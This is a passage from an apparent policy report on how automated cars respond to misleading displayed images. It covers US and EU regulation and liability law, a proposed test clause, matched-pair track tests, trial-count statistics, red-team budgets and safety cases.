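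The bigger limitation is that neither test includes a picture. The steel plate checks whether a strong radar echo triggers false braking, and the parked cars check whether the system detects that its path is clear. A car that passes both tests could still brake for a van on a billboard, as the Li Auto L9 did. The tests also don't cover stop signs, because emergency braking responds to imminent collisions, not traffic rules.

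NHTSA issued FMVSS 127 in 2024 and gave most manufacturers until September 2029 to comply. In January 2025, the carmakers' main trade group asked a federal appeals court to overturn it.

UN Regulation 152 sets a broader duty for cars and vans but has no equivalent numerical limit. Manufacturers must design emergency braking to avoid acting in "situations where there is no risk of an imminent collision". They must demonstrate this in an assessment that includes a list of false-reaction scenarios, mostly ordinary ones such as vehicles turning at a junction. The duty would cover braking for a pedestrian pictured in a bus advertisement, though the list doesn't include that scenario.

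Countries can also narrow the assessment when they adopt the regulation. The Australian Government (2021) incorporated Regulation 152 into a vehicle standard but omitted the paragraph on pedestrian targets from the appendix that contains those scenarios. A picture of a person is most likely to trigger braking in a system that detects pedestrians, so a test limited to vehicles would probably miss the problem.

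Both the UN and the United States therefore already accept that unnecessary braking can be a fault in a safety system. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UN working party plans to develop its emergency braking requirements in 2027, building on Regulation 152 and its counterpart for heavy vehicles. It could then add a printed image of a pedestrian or a picture of a van to the list of scenarios.

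## The duties of manufacturers, road authorities and people who display images

Carmakers could object that rules like these burden the wrong party, because somebody who tricks a car with a false sign chose to do it and could have avoided the harm by not displaying it. This objection is strongest for deliberate attacks. It doesn't work for the billboard that a Li Auto L9 mistook for traffic, because nobody meant to deceive a car. Even when somebody is guilty, they may be impossible to find or unable to pay for a serious injury. Punishing one prankster also does little to protect other cars, while a software update can protect a whole fleet. Courts can punish the prankster and still hold the carmaker liable for the same crash.

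### From a joke shirt to a deliberate crash

Arizona, where Jason Carr filmed his tests, prohibits people from displaying an unauthorised sign, marking or device in view of a highway if it resembles an official one. Read literally, the law covers someone who wears a stop-sign shirt as a joke. A court would probably hesitate to apply it that way, partly because the US Constitution protects expression on clothing. In *Cohen v. California* (1971), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a man who had worn a jacket with an obscene anti-draft slogan in a courthouse. The law can still require the wearer to stay out of traffic and not to pose as a crossing guard.

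An advertiser whose poster resembles a traffic sign has less free-speech protection. American courts allow more regulation of advertising than of most other speech. In *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), the Supreme Court suggested that narrow sign rules meant to protect road users might pass even its strictest test. The European Convention on Human Rights also allows proportionate limits on expression for public safety. The Vienna Convention requires its members to prohibit boards that could be mistaken for road signs.

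But these laws depend on whether an image resembles a sign, presumably to a person, and a poster of a pedestrian doesn't. Ma and colleagues made production cars display false speed limits using computed pictures that don't look like signs to most people either. Advertisers can't reasonably test every poster on every carmaker's software, which may change with the next update. It would be fairer to require them to change a poster once a road authority has reported that cars are braking for it.

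In England and Wales, a prankster who stops cars can commit a serious offence without wanting a crash. Section 22A of the Road Traffic Act 1988 makes it a crime to intentionally put something on a road or interfere with a traffic sign, without lawful authority or reasonable cause, when the danger would be obvious to a reasonable person. The maximum sentence is seven years. Planting a false stop sign beside a fast road would probably break this law, but making a taxi pause on an empty street probably wouldn't. Blocking traffic could still be a lesser offence.

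Someone who displays an image to cause a crash commits a serious crime under ordinary laws on assault, criminal damage or homicide, and freedom of expression is no defence. The harder problems are finding that person and proving their intent.

It is less clear whether the attacker has also hacked the car. *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?* (Calo, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) considers this question under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. One part of the act covers anyone who knowingly transmits information and so intentionally damages a computer without authorisation, where "damage" includes impairing the integrity of a system. The paper compares a company founder who defaces a stop sign to mislead a driverless car with a shoplifter who wears makeup to defeat facial recognition. Both have arguably transmitted information to trick a computer, even though the shoplifter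 has every right to wear makeup and the founder has no right to alter the sign.

If the act were read broadly enough to cover the stop sign, makeup or a shirt might therefore count as a hacking tool. Laws against tampering and dangerous conduct seem a better fit, because they depend on what the person did to the sign or the road. Calo and colleagues also want an exemption for research aimed at improvement and accountability. Any new offence of deceiving automated cars would need a similar exemption, or it could deter people from testing the cars.

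### Product liability in the United States

Whether an injured person can recover money from a carmaker depends mainly on state law. vLex's *Alternative Approaches To Alternative Design* describes an influential test from the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and academics. Under this test, the claimant must prove that "a reasonable alternative design" could have reduced or avoided foreseeable risks. An older test is whether the product was as safe as consumers expect. *The Contemporary Case for Consumer Expectations* (Clune, 2024) reports that about half the states have dropped or restricted the older test in favour of weighing a design's risks against its benefits.

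Proving a reasonable alternative design is difficult when the complaint is needless braking, because a stricter filter may miss real people. Suppose such a filter would prevent 200 rear-end crashes costing $40,000 each, or $8 million in total, but would also lead to one pedestrian's death. The US transport department values preventing a death at more than $13 million, so by that measure the filter would do more harm than good. A claimant would do better to propose an extra check, such as whether a figure keeps the same pose at the same place on a bus, and to test it on real pedestrians too. Even then the claim may fail, since under the New Jersey Courts' model jury instructions a design isn't automatically defective just because the proposed alternative is better on balance.

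Manufacturers also have to allow for some foreseeable misuse, which mainly means misuse by the product's users, as it does in ISO 21448. A stranger in a stop-sign shirt isn't a user, so the better question in that case is whether the manufacturer could have foreseen the risk. *When Is Misuse Reasonably Foreseeable?*, an article in In Compliance Magazine, discusses misuse that comes to light only after a sale and concludes that a judge and jury usually have to decide whether it was foreseeable. Carr's 2024 video may matter even for cars sold before it, if the manufacturer can update them remotely.

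A carmaker could also argue that the prankster's act broke the chain of causation between the design and the crash. The Sixth Circuit (2025), a federal appeals court, considered a similar argument after teenagers stole a Hyundai and a Kia and crashed them, seriously injuring one person and killing another. According to Justia, the trial court dismissed the claims, relying on Ohio cases that generally protect car owners from liability for what thieves do. The Sixth Circuit held that those cases don't control claims against manufacturers and let the design-defect claims continue.

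The decision is useful, but it doesn't establish that the cars were defective, and one of the three judges partly dissented. The claimants could also point to an unusually clear alternative design. Judge Bloomekatz wrote in the majority opinion that most other vehicles had the standard anti-theft device these cars lacked. Someone injured because a car stopped for a shirt couldn't point to a standard filter that most other cars have.

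Other courts have faced the same issue. Bloomberg Law's *Kia, Hyundai Must Continue Defending Cities’ Negligence Claims* (2025) reports that a split Ninth Circuit allowed claims by cities in Ohio and Wisconsin to proceed. New York's highest court was due to consider whether carmakers owed cities a duty to install anti-theft devices, according to the law firm Dechert. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business group, argued that foreseeability alone shouldn't create a duty to protect against other people's crimes. The Chamber lists the New York case as settled in April, so the court won't decide the question there.

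### The European Union's new liability law

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) is more favourable to injured people when somebody else helped cause the harm. It applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, a date that the *Berichtigung der Richtlinie (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected from 9 December. Older products stay under the previous directive.

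A claimant doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider reasonably foreseeable use, safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements and the product's ability to keep learning after sale. Software counts as a product, and a company that builds robotaxis for its own use counts as a manufacturer.

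According to the preamble to the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), foreseeable use includes some misuse, such as a user's lapse of concentration. Driving past a poster is normal use. A cybersecurity vulnerability can also make a product defective, according to the preamble.

Under Article 13, a third party's contribution to the damage doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability to the injured person. The preamble gives the example of someone exploiting a cybersecurity vulnerability, but the article applies to any act or omission, so a court wouldn't have to decide whether wearing a patterned shirt counts as a cyberattack. The claimant would still have to show that the car was defective, which could be hard if an expert had computed the pattern to defeat that particular model.

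The directive also makes it easier to prove a defect. Courts must presume one if the manufacturer withholds evidence it has to disclose, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. A car that broke the UN duty to avoid needless emergency braking might meet the second condition. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may have to show only that a defect is likely. The manufacturer can rebut all of these presumptions. Germany has gone further. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) reports that German courts will also be able to order third parties, such as software suppliers, to disclose evidence.

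A manufacturer isn't liable for a defect if it proves that the defect is due to compliance with legal requirements. If the law literally required cars to ignore displayed images, and a car hit a child after ignoring a crossing guard's paddle, the manufacturer could argue that the law had required the dangerous behaviour. A voluntary standard wouldn't normally provide this defence.

Another defence covers defects that nobody could have discovered with the most advanced knowledge available, whatever the company itself knew. Individual countries can limit this defence. A manufacturer would find it difficult to use for a car that reacts to a stop sign on a billboard, because the Ben-Gurion team published its results in 2020.

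### A car hit from behind after braking for a poster

Suppose an automated car travelling at 50 km/h brakes to a stop for a life-size picture of a pedestrian. The driver behind is following one second back, a gap of 14 metres, and takes 1.5 seconds to react. If both cars brake equally hard, the second driver needs a gap of 21 metres to stop in time, so the cars collide. If the driver had been following two seconds back, the gap would have been 28 metres and the cars would not have collided.

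Compensation depends partly on who is hurt. Suppose a passenger in the front car and the driver behind each lose €100,000, and a court finds the front car defective but assigns 40% of the fault to the driver behind for following too closely. Under the EU directive, the passenger can recover the full €100,000 from the manufacturer, because the driver behind is a third party. The driver's own claim might fall to €60,000. National law may let the manufacturer recover part of the passenger's compensation from the driver.

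Some US states would let the passenger collect the full amount from the manufacturer, while others would limit the claim to the manufacturer's 60%. The driver would usually recover 60% of their own losses. If the driver were 60% at fault instead, many states would bar the driver's claim.

Other facts would also change the case.

| Changed fact | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier cars had publicly braked for posters | The risk is easier to foresee | The maker can hardly argue that nobody could have discovered the defect |
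| A tested fix existed and missed no more pedestrians | The claimant has an alternative design | The fix supports a finding of defect, but a better product alone doesn't prove one |
| The car slowed gently and the driver behind was looking at a phone | The design looks more reasonable, and the driver bears most of the fault | A defect is harder to prove, and the driver's own claim may fail |
| Somebody placed the poster to cause a crash | The maker may argue that this act broke the chain of causation | The maker's liability stays the same if the car was defective |
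| An injured owner had neglected to install an update with the fix | The owner's compensation may fall | The owner's compensation may fall |

The Li Auto crash led to a dispute of this kind, but the reports describe the owner's demand and the company's smaller offer, not a court ruling. Damage from an attack on many cars at once could be harder to pay for. RAND's *Hacked Autonomous Vehicles* concludes that existing civil law can probably handle most claims from hacked vehicles, but warns that some large attacks may not be insurable. It considers hackers who gain access to cars, while a person with a poster doesn't need access.

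### What road authorities can do

Road authorities can make genuine signs easier to recognise by cleaning them, replacing faded ones and removing stickers. In the United States, they must have a method for keeping most signs above a minimum retroreflectivity. But if an authority inspects its signs once a year, a sticker will stay up for about six months on average before an inspector finds it. A robotaxi that passes daily could report it within a day, if its software detected that the sign no longer matched the map.

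Poor maintenance doesn't always make a road authority liable. In *Gorringe v Calderdale* (2004), the House of Lords, then the United Kingdom's highest court, rejected a driver's claim that a council should have repainted a worn "SLOW" marking, because drivers were responsible for their own speed. That reasoning is less persuasive for a car with no driver, but it suggests that carmakers can't count on authorities to pay damages when markings are missing.

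Digital records can help cars check signs. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 allows the government to require traffic authorities to supply digital information about measures such as speed limits and road closures. Like a stored map, this information could reveal an altered sign but couldn't confirm that a crossing guard's paddle is genuine, and it may be wrong or out of date.

A carmaker may also be responsible for such errors. In the European Union, a service such as a continuous supply of traffic data for navigation can count as part of a product. If the manufacturer controls the service, it can be liable for harm caused by faulty data. A car that becomes unsafe when it loses its internet connection could also be defective, so a car shouldn't need a live record to obey a stop sign.

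Billboard rules can prevent some of these images from being displayed. US federal guidance from 2007 recommends that electronic billboards show each image for eight seconds. The half-second stop sign in the Ben-Gurion experiment would break such a rule, but an advertiser could comply by showing the same sign for longer. A ban on imitation road signs would cover that advertisement, but not a realistic picture of a pedestrian. Authorities could also require billboard owners to protect their screens from hackers. None of these rules would apply to a picture on a passing van or a shirt.

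## How a testable requirement could be written

Rules for billboards and signs can't keep every misleading picture away from traffic, so part of the protection has to come from the car. A requirement on the car works only if a laboratory can tell which cars meet it. There are four obvious ways to word one:

- Ignore everything: the car must ignore every displayed image.
- Official signs only: the car must ignore every image that is not an official sign.
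- Careful driver: the car must respond no worse than a competent and careful human driver.
- No dangerous response: the manufacturer must show that no foreseeable image causes a dangerous response.

### Comparing the four clauses

| Clause | Can a laboratory test it? | Effect on missed detections | Does it favour one kind of equipment? | Does it cover patterns that no human would notice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
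| Ignore everything | Yes, easily | Makes the car miss every real sign | Yes, detailed maps | Yes, but only by giving up real signs too |
| Official signs only | Only in part | Probably increases them | Yes, maps and digital records | False signs yes, hidden signs no |
| Careful driver | Only after measuring how people respond | Limits them | No | Yes |
| No dangerous response | It can prove failure but not success | Limits them, if "dangerous" includes missing a real sign | No | Yes, if the pattern is foreseeable |

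"Ignore everything" is the easiest clause to test. The laboratory drives the car past the same spot with and without an image and checks that it behaves the same way. But a car that drove through every stop sign missing from its map would also pass this test.

To comply with an "official signs only" clause, a car would need a record of which signs are authorised. If a laboratory put identical stop signs at two junctions, with the road owner's permission for only one of them, the car's cameras, radar and lidar would record the same thing at both. The clause also covers only what the car must ignore, so a car that missed a real stop sign because of a sticker would still comply.

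The UN rules already include the careful-driver clause, and groups that usually disagree have criticised it for lacking an objective measure. In comments to NHTSA, Consumer Reports (2026) calls comparison with a careful driver insufficient without objective criteria. The carmakers' trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), objects that nobody can currently quantify it. According to *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025), the comparison could use any measure, such as accidents, traffic violations or changes in traffic flow.

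A laboratory could measure the human benchmark for a single image, but the test would be expensive because it would need many drivers. If 60 people drove towards a soft wall with a road painted on it and 57 stopped in time, the measured failure rate would be 5%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 14%. Each person could take part only once, because the wall would not surprise them a second time.

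The careful-driver clause works well for computed patterns. If a pattern has no effect on people, any car that reacts dangerously to it has done worse than a person. The clause requires less for images that also fool people. A car with lidar could hit a painted wall and still comply if most careful drivers would also hit it.

"No dangerous response" comes closest to what matters, but no number of successful tests can prove that a failure will never happen. The word "foreseeable" is also a problem. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation complains that the draft UN rules don't specify how many "reasonably foreseeable" situations a manufacturer has to consider, which creates "an infinite test space". A laboratory needs a defined range of images and a measurable failure rate.

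### An illustrative clause

The example clause below was written for this report and doesn't come from any standard or proposal. It limits dangerous responses and refers to the careful driver only to define which signs count. Its numbers are starting points.

> A sign, signal or written instruction is "genuine" if a careful driver with a clear view of it would obey it. The ADS shall not hit a solid obstacle in its path, whatever picture is on it, if braking at 5 m/s² after a delay of 0.5 seconds would have prevented the collision. It shall respond to a person at least as safely when there is an image on or near the person as when there is none. It shall respond to genuine closures, detours and instructions from road safety agents. No other text shall change its route, and no text shall cause it to drive at a person or obstacle. The ADS shall obey genuine signs and signals that apply to it.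 Its response to a picture of a person, or to any other image that resembles a sign to people or to a recognition model, shall stay within these limits: if another vehicle is less than two seconds behind, the ADS shall not brake harder than 2 m/s² or lose more than 10 km/h; otherwise it may stop, braking at up to 3 m/s², but shall move off again within five seconds.

The definition doesn't depend on whether a sign has legal authority, which sensors can't detect. A convincing fake on a post counts as genuine, so a car may obey it. A real stop sign with a sticker on it also counts as genuine if a careful driver would still stop, so the car must stop too. The laboratory can sort its images in advance by showing them to a panel of people, much as Ma and colleagues did in their survey. That costs far less than measuring how people drive.

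Paragraph 5 limits both how hard the car may brake and how much speed it may lose, because even gentle braking can cause a collision if it goes on long enough. In the earlier example, a driver follows one second behind at 50 km/h, with a gap of 14 metres. If the car ahead slows by 10 km/h, the gap shrinks by only about 4 metres, but if it stops completely, the gap closes. The car may stop for a doubtful sign when the road behind is clear.

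The limits are stricter than the 4 m/s² deceleration in the UN drafts. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a May 2026 proposal set that figure in a table about falling back to a "mitigated risk condition", a state that reduces risk when the system can't continue normally. Braking that hard may be reasonable when a sensor has failed, but it is too hard a response to a picture on a shirt.

The clause doesn't mention cameras, lidar or maps. AAMVA (2026), the association of North American motor vehicle agencies, supports the UN rules because they likewise set out what the system must achieve and leave the choice of sensors to the manufacturer. In the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), the researcher Siddartha Khastgir also describes the rules as technology neutral.

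American brake rules don't cover how a car responds to displayed images. *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026), a review by the law firm Covington, describes NHTSA's June proposal to adapt its brake standard for cars without pedals. Those cars would still have to meet the stopping distances, but the standard doesn't address whether the brakes act "appropriately given a specific driving scenario". NHTSA treats that as a separate question about the automated driving system.

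### A test plan with matched pairs

A car that ignores real signs could pass a test that used only fake ones. The test therefore needs to pair each misleading image with a real counterpart that requires a different response.

| Type | Misleading version | Genuine counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Painted road | A soft panel across the lane, painted to match the road; the car must stop | The same road without the panel; the car must carry on |
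| Picture of a person | A life-size pedestrian printed on a parked bus; the car must stay within the braking limits | A soft dummy that moves out from in front of the same bus; the car must stop |
| Sign on clothing | A dummy at the kerb in a stop-sign shirt; braking limits apply | A dummy crossing guard in the road with a raised stop paddle; the car must stop and wait |
| Sign in an advertisement | A stop sign shown briefly on a roadside screen; braking limits apply | A stop sign on a post at a junction; the car must stop |
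| Computed pattern | A picture on a van that a recognition model detects as a stop sign; braking limits apply | A real stop sign with a computed sticker; the car must stop |
| Written text | "Turn right" on an advertisement for a car park; the car must keep to its route | "Turn right" on a detour board at a roadblock; the car must turn |

A car passes a pair only if it responds correctly to both versions. A car that ignores every sign would respond correctly to all the fake signs and wrongly to all the real ones. Its average score would be 50%, but it would pass none of the sign pairs. A car that stops for every sign would also pass none of them.

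The laboratory also needs a neutral version of each scene, such as a dummy in a plain shirt or a screen showing an ordinary advertisement. Carr's videos did not include neutral versions.

Each pair should then be run in different conditions:

| Condition | Settings |
|---|---|
| Position | Three places for each image, at different heights or distances from the lane |
| Speed | 30, 50 and 80 km/h, or three other speeds within the car's operational design domain |
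| Light | Daylight, low sun, and headlights at night |
| Following traffic | None, or a soft dummy car one second behind |

Six types of image in 54 sets of conditions make 324 pairs. Adding the neutral version to each pair brings the total to 972 runs. At ten minutes each, they would take 162 hours, or about four working weeks. Some combinations are unrealistic, such as a crossing guard on a road with 80 km/h traffic, and the laboratory should replace them with more trials at realistic speeds.

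The props have to resemble real objects to every sensor. A foam wall might return a much weaker radar echo than a real one, so a car that relied on radar could fail for a reason unrelated to the picture. The laboratory should measure each prop's radar and lidar echoes before using it in a test.

Simulation can cover many more conditions. Under the new UN rules, virtual testing tools must meet strict credibility criteria, UN News reports. Proposed guidance would let authorities run their own confirmatory tests in simulation, including at or beyond the edge of the operational design domain, according to GlobalAutoRegs. But a simulated shirt may not wrinkle or reflect headlights as a real one does. It would be sensible to search for the worst conditions in simulation and repeat those on a track.

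Two laboratories testing the same car should also get the same result. Another draft, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, refers to ISO/IEC 17025, a standard for the competence and impartiality of testing laboratories, but wouldn't require laboratories to be accredited. Accreditation seems worth requiring for a test with a pass mark, because a small difference in how a laboratory lights a shirt could decide whether a car passes.

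### How many trials are enough

If a car fails a fraction *p* of trials, its chance of getting through *n* independent trials without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still plausible at the 95% confidence level is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

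*p* ≈ 3/*n*

In the table, one trial is a matched pair with its neutral version, which takes half an hour.

| Trials without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Time on the track | Chance that a car with a true failure rate of 0.1% passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 15 hours | 97% |
| 300 | 1% | 150 hours | 74% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,500 hours | 5% |

The 324 pairs in the test plan are therefore enough to support a claim that the failure rate is below 1%. To support a claim that it is below 0.1%, the laboratory would need about nine months of working days.

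The last column shows a drawback of requiring a perfect score. A car with a failure rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the 1% limit, would still fail a 300-trial test about a quarter of the time. If the laboratory instead ran about 475 trials and allowed one failure, the test would support the same 1% limit, and this car would pass 92% of the time.

These figures assume that the trials are independent, but repeated runs with the same picture usually aren't. Wang and colleagues' 90 sticker runs, for example, provided little more information than 30 would have, because repeats always gave the same result. If the 324 pairs used only six designs, and the result depended entirely on the design, the laboratory would have only six independent trials. Even a perfect score would then be consistent with a failure rate of 39%. The laboratory should print a new design for each pair instead of using each shirt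 54 times.

The UN drafts don't settle how many tests are enough. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission proposed guidance in April 2026 on testing how a system falls back to a safer state, and removed earlier references to statistical methods for choosing the sample size. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that another Commission proposal from the same day would encourage manufacturers to explain, using calculations, how they chose the number of people in other tests. Similar calculations for images would at least let an authority see whether a manufacturer had counted 54 runs with one shirt as 54 independent trials.

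### Why the sample doesn't protect against an attacker

Testing a random sample of images measures how often a car fails on average, but an attacker needs only one image that works. Suppose only one of 1,000 possible pictures fools the car, and it does so every time. The average failure rate is 0.1%. A laboratory that picked a picture at random for each of 300 trials would have a 74% chance of missing that picture. It could then correctly report that the failure rate was below 1%. An attacker who found the picture could succeed every time and post the file online for others to print.

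Attackers also choose their pictures deliberately. A random selection of advertisements would be very unlikely to include anything like the pictures Ma and colleagues computed.

One partial answer is to hire an independent team to try to fool the car within fixed limits. The team might get access to the car's recognition model, four weeks and 60 physical designs. If none of the 60 fools the car, the 3/*n* calculation gives an upper limit of about 5% on the share of such a team's designs that would.

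That gives less protection against an attacker who tries more than once. At a 5% success rate per design, ten independent designs would have about a 40% chance of including one that works. To get that chance below 10%, the success rate per design would have to be about 1%. To support that figure, the team would have to test roughly 285 designs without a success, nearly 30 times as many as the attacker tries. Access to the model helps make up the difference, since most outsiders don't have it, and software can reject weak designs before anyone prints them.

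A fixed budget also makes cars easier to compare. If the team fools one car with its fifth design but can't fool another with 60, the second car is probably harder to attack.

If an authority publishes every test picture, manufacturers can train their software on those pictures without making it any better at recognising others. The authority could instead publish the types of image and the braking limits, and keep the pictures themselves secret until the day of the test. A car that did much better on old, published pictures than on new ones would probably have been trained for the test.

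The proposed UN guidance leaves limited room for testing with secret pictures. Under an SAE International proposal, an assessor who wanted more scenarios would have to tell the manufacturer which ones and ask for further evidence, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Under another draft, if a car appeared to fail, the assessor would give the results to the manufacturer, which would repeat the tests and fix the problem if it got the same result, GlobalAutoRegs reports. This is fair to the manufacturer, because the laboratory may have made a mistake. But the picture would no longer be secret, so the authority should check the repair with new pictures of the same type.

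Fleet reports can reveal failures too rare to show up in a track test. Suppose each of 2,500 robotaxis passes 20 life-size pictures of people a day. If one picture in 10,000 causes hard braking, the fleet will have about five such events a day. A track test with 300 trials would miss the problem 97% of the time.

Consumer Reports wants crash reports to include the number of miles driven, because a crash count alone can't show how safe a system is. For failures involving displayed images, the number of pictures passed would be even more useful, though the car can count only those it recognises as pictures. Consumer Reports also wants companies to report whether remote assistance was involved, which would help distinguish a software error from a remote worker's wrong answer.

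Investigators also need to know what the camera recorded. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the May proposal to amend the global text specified that visual recordings should run from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it. A car at 50 km/h travels 97 metres in seven seconds, so the recording would normally include the image that made it brake. But the recording helps only if needless hard braking triggers it even without a collision.

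### Fixed tests or a safety case

A fixed list of tests treats every manufacturer alike. A car either stops for the painted wall or hits it, however well the manufacturer's documents are written. Buyers and courts can also understand the result. In a December 2024 Consumer Reports survey of 2,130 American adults, 59% strongly supported a "vision test" for automated vehicles and another 20% somewhat supported one. In its comments, Consumer Reports calls for enforceable standards with objective criteria.

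The Alliance for Automotive Innovation also wants objective tests based on scenarios, with clear criteria for passing. American vehicle standards have to be objective and manufacturers certify their own cars, so its argument supports a fixed list of images, although it doesn't propose one. The Alliance claims that no country has enough technical capacity to assess safety cases in the depth that the UN rules call for. Its members have an interest in lighter review, but the claim is plausible for a technology this new.

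The argument for a safety case is that no list can include every picture, and that the manufacturer knows things about its car that a track test can't show. For example, if the software is built so that written text can never make a stationary car move forward, an assessor can confirm this by checking the design, but not by testing the car with any number of boards.

Safety cases have support from industry and government agencies. OICA and CLEPA, which represent carmakers and parts suppliers, told the UN forum in June that the approach ensures high levels of safety and leaves room for innovation, according to the session report on GlobalAutoRegs. AAMVA wants NHTSA to require safety cases, but only with independent review, public summaries and regular updates based on how the cars perform. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Vehicles* promotes the organization's own standard, UL 4600,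 which covers risk analysis, testing and how to build a safety case.

Manufacturers write their own safety cases, and Consumer Reports warns that without independent assessment these could become "unreviewed self-attestations". The Alliance for Automotive Innovation wants to let manufacturers use their own employees as reviewers if those employees work separately from the development team. Employees may understand the system better than outsiders, but they have more reason to overlook an awkward result. An outside team that tests how cars respond to images would be a useful check on both employee and independent reviewers.

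A standard can combine tests with safety cases, as the European Union's approval rules on EUR-Lex already do. An SAE proposal summarised by GlobalAutoRegs would let an assessor ask for tests of situations missing from a manufacturer's evidence. For example, an assessor who noticed that a safety case didn't cover painted walls could ask for a test with a painted wall.

The United States could do something similar by putting the paired tests in a vehicle standard and the safety case in a separate regulation about documents and reporting. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation argues that safety cases belong in that kind of regulation because a vehicle standard has to concern measurable performance.

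A voluntary safety case would probably achieve little. In June, NHTSA withdrew AV STEP, its proposed voluntary programme for automated vehicles. Covington reports that, judging by industry comments, few companies would have joined, and that safety advocates doubted a voluntary programme would be comprehensive enough. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill in Congress, would direct NHTSA to write binding safety rules for automated vehicles.

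Software updates are a good reason to have both, because repeating all 972 runs after each update would take another four weeks. The safety case could set out which changes require which tests. A new map format might not need any of the shirt tests, while a retrained sign detector would need all the sign pairs again, with new pictures.
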